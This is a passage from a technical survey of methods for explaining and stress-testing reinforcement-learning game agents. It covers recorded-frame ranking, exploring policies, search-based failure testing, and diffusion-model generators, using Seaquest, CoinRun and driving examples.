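The same researchers had identified the network's object detectors from a few thousand recorded frames, spaced well apart. To check the results, they edited the network's weights to make it blind to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while the share it lost to enemies moving left stayed at 0.16%, so the recorded frames had identified a feature that the agent used.

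### Reaching unusual states through legal moves

Recorded frames show only what happened, which is their main weakness, but a longer recording captures more rare situations. If a situation comes up about once an hour, the 11 minutes of play that trained each Atari generator have a 17% chance of including it, while a ten-hour recording almost certainly includes it. A longer recording will not help if the agent's own policy never leads to the situation.

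In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) let the agent play up to a random moment, have an exploring policy make the moves for a fixed number of steps, and then return control to the agent. The viewer sees a video of what the agent does next. Frost and colleagues contrast this with generating frames directly, because every state they show can be reached through legal moves.

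The test of the videos used an agent in a simple grid of four connected rooms. The agent usually reached its goal from the room where it had trained and usually failed from another. Each participant watched ten videos and then had to choose, from three options, how the agent would behave in the unfamiliar room.

| Videos shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| After the exploring policy | 36% |
| Containing the most critical states | 15% |
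| Chosen at random | 4% |
| *Expected from guessing* | *33%* |

With only ten people per group, those who watched the exploring videos did significantly better than the others but barely better than guessing. Their advantage came mostly from not being misled. The other videos all began in the room where the agent was competent, so viewers presumably expected it to do well everywhere. A sorted list of recorded frames could mislead people in the same way. In a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, the three groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant difference.

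The researchers had also programmed an ideal exploring policy by hand, which is much harder to do for Seaquest. An easier substitute is to force a short burst of random moves, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar with 10 or 20 moves.

Their experiments also give a reason to distrust extreme values in unfamiliar states. In normal play, the agent's value errors were small and about equally often too high and too low. In states that its own policy would not reach, the agent always overestimated their value. If this holds for other agents, a search for high values will tend to find unfamiliar frames that the agent overrates, and a search for low values may miss unfamiliar frames that are dangerous. A researcher can detect the error in a reachable state by letting the agent play on from there.

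### Searching for failures in the environment

If the goal is to find failures, a program can search for them directly. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a method that builds new runs from recorded ones. It cuts two runs at points where the agent's Q-values for each action are nearly the same in both, then joins the start of one run to the end of the other. Occasionally it alters a state slightly and lets the agent continue from there. It favors runs with a low reward, runs that a separate classifier predicts will fail, and runs with a small average gap between the probabilities of the agent's top two actions.

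With the same number of test runs, STARLA found 2,367 failures in a pole-balancing task, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. About a third of the random runs in the pole-balancing task failed, so these results are weak evidence about finding rare failures in a strong agent.

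Joining two runs can produce one that could never happen, so the researchers executed the final runs to check them. But when the agent departed from the planned run, they showed it the stored state instead of the real one, and kept the run if the agent then made the planned move. Some of the failures may therefore depend on slightly wrong input. The researchers also expect that random testing could do better where simulation is simple and fast, as it is in many Atari games.

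Other methods change only the starting conditions, so everything afterwards follows the environment's rules. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, train a classifier on the agent's failures during training. They use it to search for difficult starts and run the agent only on those most likely to make it fail. Fixed rules exclude impossible tasks, such as parking in an occupied space. In tests on parking, a walking robot and a self-driving car, their search found 50% more failures than using the classifier to pick starts from a large random sample.

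Such searches get less useful information from a very good agent. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that every successful pole-balancing run earns the same reward, so a tester cannot tell from reward which one came closest to failing. They first test the starting states a person would expect to be hardest, then spread the remaining tests evenly. This reduced the testing effort by more than half compared with random testing. In Seaquest, a hard starting state might have the submarine deep under water with little oxygen and one diver aboard.

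*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five other methods, including one that generates starting conditions with a diffusion model. It gave each method 12 hours and averaged the results over five repetitions. MDPFuzz, which repeatedly alters earlier starts, found the most crashes.

| | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Diffusion model |
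|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot: crashes found | 8,026 | 11,945 | 1,050 |
| Walking robot: share of tests that crashed | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Walking robot: kinds of crash behavior | 15.8 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Driving simulator: crashes found | 157 | 291 | 188 |
| Driving simulator: share of tests that crashed | 6.6% | 15.2% | 7.9% |
| Driving simulator: kinds of crash behavior | 6.2 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

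For the walking robot, the generative method was worse than random testing in every respect. It was slower, and a smaller share of its tests ended in a crash. In the more complex driving simulator, it found a few more crashes than random testing and the widest variety of any method. This is indirect evidence about latent searches, because the model generates simulator settings, not pictures for the agent, but it suggests that a learned generator is more useful in complex environments than in simple ones.

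The methods mostly found crashes from different starts, which is a good reason to combine them. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more reliable agent completed the task from the same start. The same check would work in Atari. A saved Seaquest state in which one agent suffocates was not hopeless if another agent can survive from it.

### Choosing between them

| | Sorted recordings | Exploring through legal moves | Searching for failing runs | Generated frames |
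|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the game reach the state? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the starts are valid and the agent sees the real states | Unknown until someone finds a match |
| Coverage of unseen situations | None beyond the recording | As wide as the exploring policy can reach | Whatever the search may vary | Mostly new combinations of things in the training frames |
| Main cost | One pass through the agent per frame | A second policy and more play | Up to thousands of runs | About four hours of training per generator, plus the search |
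| Main risk of misleading the viewer | Hiding what the agent rarely encounters | Making rare situations look common | Blaming the agent for an impossible task | Mistaking the generator's errors for the agent's |

Recorded frames are the better choice when generating play takes little compute and the question is about ordinary play. The Seaquest flaw meets both conditions, since an agent that regularly suffocates produces plenty of low-oxygen frames. The four hours it takes to train a generator could instead be spent recording more play. If the emulator and agent manage 1,000 decisions a second, four hours give 14.4 million decisions, or about 267 hours of play at normal speed.

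Generated frames are more useful when new play is slow, expensive or dangerous and the researcher has only a fixed set of recordings. The case for them is therefore weaker in Atari, where most of the published examples come from, than for a robot or a car with a camera. But without a simulator, a researcher has no easy way to confirm what the generated images suggest. Generated frames may also help when a rare situation combines familiar parts, such as an almost empty oxygen bar with enemies on both sides, but they are unlikely to help when those parts never appear in the recordings.

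A combined procedure starts with the cheapest step:

1. Record several hours of play, including some bursts of random moves, and save the emulator's state with each frame. The game's own memory is only 128 bytes, so half a million copies take up about 64 megabytes, plus whatever the emulator adds.
2. Sort the frames by the target function and remove near-duplicates. Watch the top 20 with a few seconds of play on either side, and compare them with 20 random frames.
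3. Sort the same recording by surprise to find misjudged states with ordinary values.
4. If the recording lacks the situations of interest, train a generator and search with the same target function.
5. Find the nearest real frame for every generated one. Instead of pixels, compare the activity of the agent's last hidden layer, as Huang and colleagues did for their clusters. Then check the match by eye, because this layer may treat two frames as alike when they differ only in something the agent ignores.
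6. Load the saved state of each good match and let the agent play on. If a generated frame has no good match, use it as a target for further exploration, and do not count it as evidence of a flaw until real play has produced something like it.

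## Searching over sequences and with newer generators

Rupprecht and colleagues' generator can draw a Seaquest submarine with almost no oxygen left, but a single image does not show whether the submarine is rising or whether it surfaces in time. A search over sequences returns a short run of play that shows both.

### What a single frame leaves out

A stack of four frames shows movement, but it doesn't include the memory of an agent with a recurrent network. Such a network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, so the agent can act differently on two identical screens. A researcher who gives the agent a single generated frame therefore also has to supply a hidden state. The obvious choice is all zeros, but that state normally occurs only at the start of a game.

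An agent can also use the game itself as memory. In Amidar, filled-in track segments show where the player has been, so an agent with no internal memory can still avoid repeating them. *Saliency as causality*, an online article about a recurrent game-playing agent, describes this as external memory. If a generated frame blurs the filled-in segments, the agent loses this record and may make a move that looks foolish, although it would have moved sensibly in the real game.

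### Putting the agent inside the generator

Lee Sharkey and colleagues built a generator that produces whole sequences of play for a recurrent agent in CoinRun, a platform game. Their project page, *Saliency as causality*, is an unfinished draft with placeholders for several figures and all the statistics. *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a slide deck by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues that Sharkey presented, lists the searches they ran.

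To calculate how a change at step 1 affects the agent's value at step 20, the gradient has to pass through the agent, its action, the game's response and the next screen at every step in between. The real game is not differentiable, so the gradient stops at the first action. The team therefore trained a differentiable network to imitate the game.

The generator is a variational autoencoder with the agent built into its decoder. From one latent vector, the decoder produces a sequence step by step:

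1. A simulator, which is a recurrent network with 1,024 units, computes the situation in the game, and a small convolutional network draws it.
2. The agent receives the picture, updates its hidden state and chooses an action.
3. The action goes back into the simulator, which computes the next situation.

The agent's weights stay frozen while the generator trains so that the decoder learns only how the game behaves, but it could still learn the agent's habits instead. If the agent always clears the buzzsaws, for instance, the simulator has no examples of what happens when the agent lands on one. The team checked this by replacing the agent with an untrained one and with a program that always jumps to the right. They say the simulated game's behavior was still roughly realistic in both cases, but they give no measurements.

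### Targets for a whole sequence

The search works as before: it adjusts the latent vector and leaves every weight alone. The targets can now refer to time.

| Target | What the search changes |
|---|---|
| High or low value | The agent's value over the sequence |
| Rising or falling value | The value in the second half minus the value in the first half |
| Chosen actions | How many of the agent's actions match a given list |
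| Hidden unit | The activity of one unit in the agent's hidden state |

Searching for falling value is the most interesting addition because it can find unexpected failures. Suppose the agent's value over four steps is 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 in one sequence, and 0.5 throughout in another. A search for low average value would select the second sequence, in which nothing happens, while a search for falling value would select the first, in which something went wrong or the agent changed its estimate for no good reason.

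Value can also fall because the agent has just collected a reward. In Seaquest, it drops whenever a torpedo hits, because the expected future reward no longer includes those points. A search for failures in such a game should count the rewards received during the sequence, as the measure of surprise for recorded frames does. CoinRun gives a reward only at the coin, which should avoid the problem, but the simulator sometimes continues the level after the agent has reached the coin. A search for falling value could easily select sequences with that error.

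The draft reports few results in detail. When the team searched for sequences that strongly activated single hidden units, they could not tell what most of the units encoded. Searching for joint activity in groups of units produced sequences that looked more meaningful, but the draft has a placeholder where it should name what the groups represent.

The team also tested one interpretation by intervening on the agent's hidden state. Whenever the state moved in the direction associated with buzzsaws, they moved it in the direction associated with boxes, which are safe to land on. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. This is the right kind of test, but the figures are missing, so the size of the effect can't be determined.

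The generated runs use only the agent's most likely action at each step. If that action always has a probability of 90%, only 12% of real 20-step runs consist entirely of such actions, so the search ignores most of what the agent might do. The team also had to turn the game's backgrounds black to make it easier to imitate, and CaveFlyer, which has more complicated movement, seemed too hard for a simulator of this size. They expected more modern architectures to do better.

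### Why diffusion models keep small objects

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images and that diffusion models have become the standard for image generation. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) introduced DIAMOND, an agent that learns to play an Atari game inside a diffusion model of that game.

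A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the computer adds random noise to a real frame, and the network has to recover the original. DIAMOND's network also receives the preceding frames and actions, so it learns to predict what comes next. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(x^{\tau}_{t+1}, \tau, x_{\le t}, a_{\le t}) - x_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the next frame, $x^{\tau}_{t+1}$ is the same frame with an amount of noise set by $\tau$, and $x_{\le t}$ and $a_{\le t}$ are the earlier frames and actions. To generate a frame, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it in several steps.

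This is still a squared error, which is lowest on average for a faint smear when the ball could be in several places. An ordinary autoencoder outputs that smear, but a diffusion model uses it only as a first estimate. The model moves the noisy image partway toward the estimate, keeping some of the noise, and predicts again. The remaining noise makes one position slightly more plausible than the others, so the next estimate gives that position more weight, and after a few steps the image shows a single ball.

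Alonso and colleagues show this effect in Boxing, where the opponent's movements are unpredictable. The opponent was blurred after a single denoising step but sharp after several. The player's boxer was sharp either way, because the model was given the agent's action. They chose three steps per frame.

The model also has direct access to detail because it receives the earlier frames in full. Each frame has 64 by 64 pixels in three colors, or 12,288 numbers, whereas the generator in the main study has to represent everything about a frame with 100 numbers.

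### DIAMOND then and now

Alonso and colleagues compared DIAMOND with IRIS, an earlier system that compresses each frame into a set of discrete codes. In sequences from IRIS, an enemy in Asterix turned into a reward and back again, and bricks and scores in Breakout changed for no reason. These errors did not appear in the DIAMOND sequences they show. The scores after about two hours of play mostly agree:

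| Game | Agent trained in IRIS | Agent trained in DIAMOND | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 3,699 | 8,503 |
| Breakout | 84 | 133 | 31 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | 20,673 | 7,845 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 661 | 551 | 42,055 |

Seaquest is the most important exception. Both agents played it very badly, so their recordings probably contain few examples of refilling oxygen or carrying several divers, and a better generator cannot make up for that shortage.

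When it appeared, DIAMOND was the best agent trained entirely inside a learned model. In 2026 it is still a strong baseline, but it is slow to train. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports comparable overall results with 17 hours of training on Breakout, compared with 75 for DIAMOND. In *JEDI*, Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) run the diffusion on frames compressed to 1,024 numbers. Their model trains in 38 hours instead of 98 and generates more than three times as fast.

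The faster model, JEDI, is not necessarily better for examining an existing agent. A DQN needs pictures as input, but JEDI learns its compressed frames without having to reconstruct pictures from them. A researcher would have to train a separate decoder, which could again fail to reproduce the ball. DIAMOND produces pixels directly, but its frames are smaller than the 84 by 84 pixels the DQN expects, so the search would need a differentiable resizing step.

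### Steering a diffusion model toward extreme values

Searching through DIAMOND involves a much longer chain of calculations than searching through an autoencoder. For a sequence of 20 frames with three denoising steps each, the gradient must pass through the denoising network 60 times, and through the agent at every frame. The search must also adjust more numbers, since the starting noise for 20 frames has about 246,000 values.

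The closest published work comes from driving and robotics. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) takes a diffusion model that generates video of what happens after a given series of actions, and adjusts its starting noise until the video shows a failure. The actions and the noise together determine the video, so the noise serves as the latent vector. Computing exact gradients through the model's 50 or so denoising steps uses a lot of memory, and the gradients can vanish. *StressDream* instead calculates how the finished video should change and shifts the noise in the same direction.

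They also need a penalty to keep the noise ordinary, and the obvious one fails. In a normal distribution the most probable single point is zero, but a long list of random draws is never close to zero. With $D$ numbers its length is almost always close to $\sqrt{D}$, which for one DIAMOND frame is about 111, give or take 2. A penalty that pulled the noise toward zero would push it into a region the model never met in training. Seo and colleagues penalize

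$$\left(\lVert \epsilon \rVert - \sqrt{D}\right)^2$$

instead, where $\epsilon$ is the noise, and add two terms that keep patterns from forming in it.

They tested this on a simulated car whose steering reverses at random in 20% of steps, where they could calculate which drives might end in a forbidden zone. The full method found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms. Random sampling missed many of the possible failures, and the method without the penalty generated failures that could not happen.

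Another approach, called guidance, leaves the starting noise alone and nudges the image toward the target at each denoising step. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* explains that the model's own prediction keeps the image plausible while the guidance term moves it toward the target. Guidance takes less computation, but in the car experiment it produced many impossible failures.

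A researcher can also start from a real frame, optimize its pixels, and use the diffusion model as a filter. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes this method for networks that output a number, such as a value estimate. The filter adds some noise to the altered frame and then removes it, which erases changes that don't belong in a real image. In Atari, it might also erase the ball, since a dot two pixels wide looks much like the artifacts the filter is meant to remove.

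Lim and colleagues point out that the games in the standard Atari benchmark are deterministic, so a saved state and a list of actions lead to exactly one future. Whatever the method, noise should affect only what the screen doesn't determine, such as the opponent's next move in Boxing. If different noise makes a wall of bricks vanish, the model misrepresents the game. A safer search would start from recorded states and vary only a few forced actions. The emulator could then replay the same start and actions, which is impossible for a single generated frame.

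### When the search exploits the generator's errors

A replay matters because a longer search can make the result worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that search a learned model for actions that lead to a goal. In one task, a dot had to pass through a door between two rooms. After 11 rounds of search, 56% of the plans worked in the real simulator. After 30 rounds, only 39% did, although the model's predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

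The model's predictions did not show which plans were bad. Among problems that the search had solved once, the predicted distance separated plans that still worked from plans that no longer did with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Measuring how close the predicted final state was to the training data did no better, at 0.47. The search had found futures that looked normal but were false. A researcher who judges a generated sequence by how realistic it looks could be misled in the same way.

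Tian and colleagues reduced the problem with a second network that infers the action taken between two consecutive predicted states. They penalized a plan when the inferred action differed from the planned one. Each predicted step covered five actions, and the two states determined only the sum of the five, so they compared sums. Success after 30 rounds rose to 76%.

Pong would need a similar adjustment because its six joystick actions produce only three paddle movements. Pressing the fire button makes no difference during a rally, so the check should compare movements rather than actions. It would detect a paddle that goes up when the agent chose "down", but not a ball that disappears.

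Both errors occur. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* froze the learned models of five well-known systems and let an outside agent play in them. In the DIAMOND example the player's paddle vanished, and in others the ball disappeared or the paddle did not respond to the agent's actions. The systems' own agents had produced consistent-looking sequences in the same models, so a generator borrowed from another system may be unreliable for examining an outside agent.

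New agents trained entirely inside the frozen models scored much lower than the original agents for all five systems, although each result comes from a single training run. DIAMOND's original agent averaged 19.7 in real Pong, while the new one averaged −9.6. The difference may be partly because normal training keeps correcting the model with fresh data from the real game, which a latent search does not do.

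Generative models are particularly weak at representing failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven models on robot tasks and found substantial gaps in how they represented the ways a robot fails. In an extreme case, Seo and colleagues found that a driving model not trained on collisions could not produce them even when the search targeted them. Searching with that model scored lower than random sampling from a version trained on collisions. The same limit may explain the missing collisions in the driving experiment with distracted pedestrians.

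### Realistic frames that change an agent's choice

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, used a diffusion model to alter what an agent sees in four Atari games, Doom and a driving simulator. Older methods add faint noise to the whole picture. The diffusion model changes the content, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crosswalk, and the result still looks like an ordinary frame. These changes often led agents to choose a different action, including agents trained to withstand misleading input. In Freeway, two versions of the method changed 23% and 51% of the actions chosen by an agent with a strong defense.

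An agent may be right to change its choice. For example, driving on is reasonable if the picture shows an empty crosswalk. Likewise, a frame generated in a latent search reveals a flaw only if the agent's response is wrong for what the frame shows.

Sun and colleagues define a valid state as one that some policy can reach, and a realistic state as one within a small distance of a valid state. Nobody can list all the valid states of a game, so they estimate this distance using the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on real frames. The error should be low for familiar images and high for strange ones. Their frames had an error of about 1, compared with 3.5 to 9.3 for older methods. They also measured how much consecutive frames differed and how closely each altered frame resembled the true one. Pushing harder for a different action made the frames less realistic.

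The autoencoder's reconstruction error is a weak test for two reasons. The method also uses the autoencoder to steer generation, so a low error partly shows that the steering worked. And an autoencoder that tends to leave out small objects will reconstruct a Pong frame better without the ball than with it, so a low error can mean that something important is missing.

### How much follow-up there has been

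As of December 2026, no published study appears to optimize a learned model of an Atari game against a fixed agent's value or the gap between its actions. StressDream's method comes closest, but the user describes the failure in words and a vision-language model checks whether the video shows it. The search does not use the value estimates of the system under test.

Few papers on explaining reinforcement learning study critical states. Saulières's survey, which has a cutoff of 2024, covers more than 250 papers. It lists eight on critical states, the latest from 2021, and 88 on policies that people can read directly, such as decision trees. Only two of the eight use Q-values to find states: the highway study by Huang and colleagues, which selects from recorded states, and the original latent search.

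*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) addresses a related problem by training a diffusion model to generate failures directly, so no search is needed afterward. In one traffic scenario, about 21% of the model's samples were failures, while a standard search method produced none.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained a model that works backward in time from an action the user expected to a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken it. They tested it on 70 people, using an agent that failed to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter, a simple relative of Minecraft. Those who saw the generated pictures were significantly better at working out what went wrong. The researchers had deliberately overtrained the agent on one fixed layout, which probably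 made its expectations unusually clear.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) changes one thing at a time in real Crafter states, without using a generator, and records how the agent's value estimate changes. Every picture comes from the game, so a strange response can only come from the agent. However, the researcher has to decide in advance what to change.
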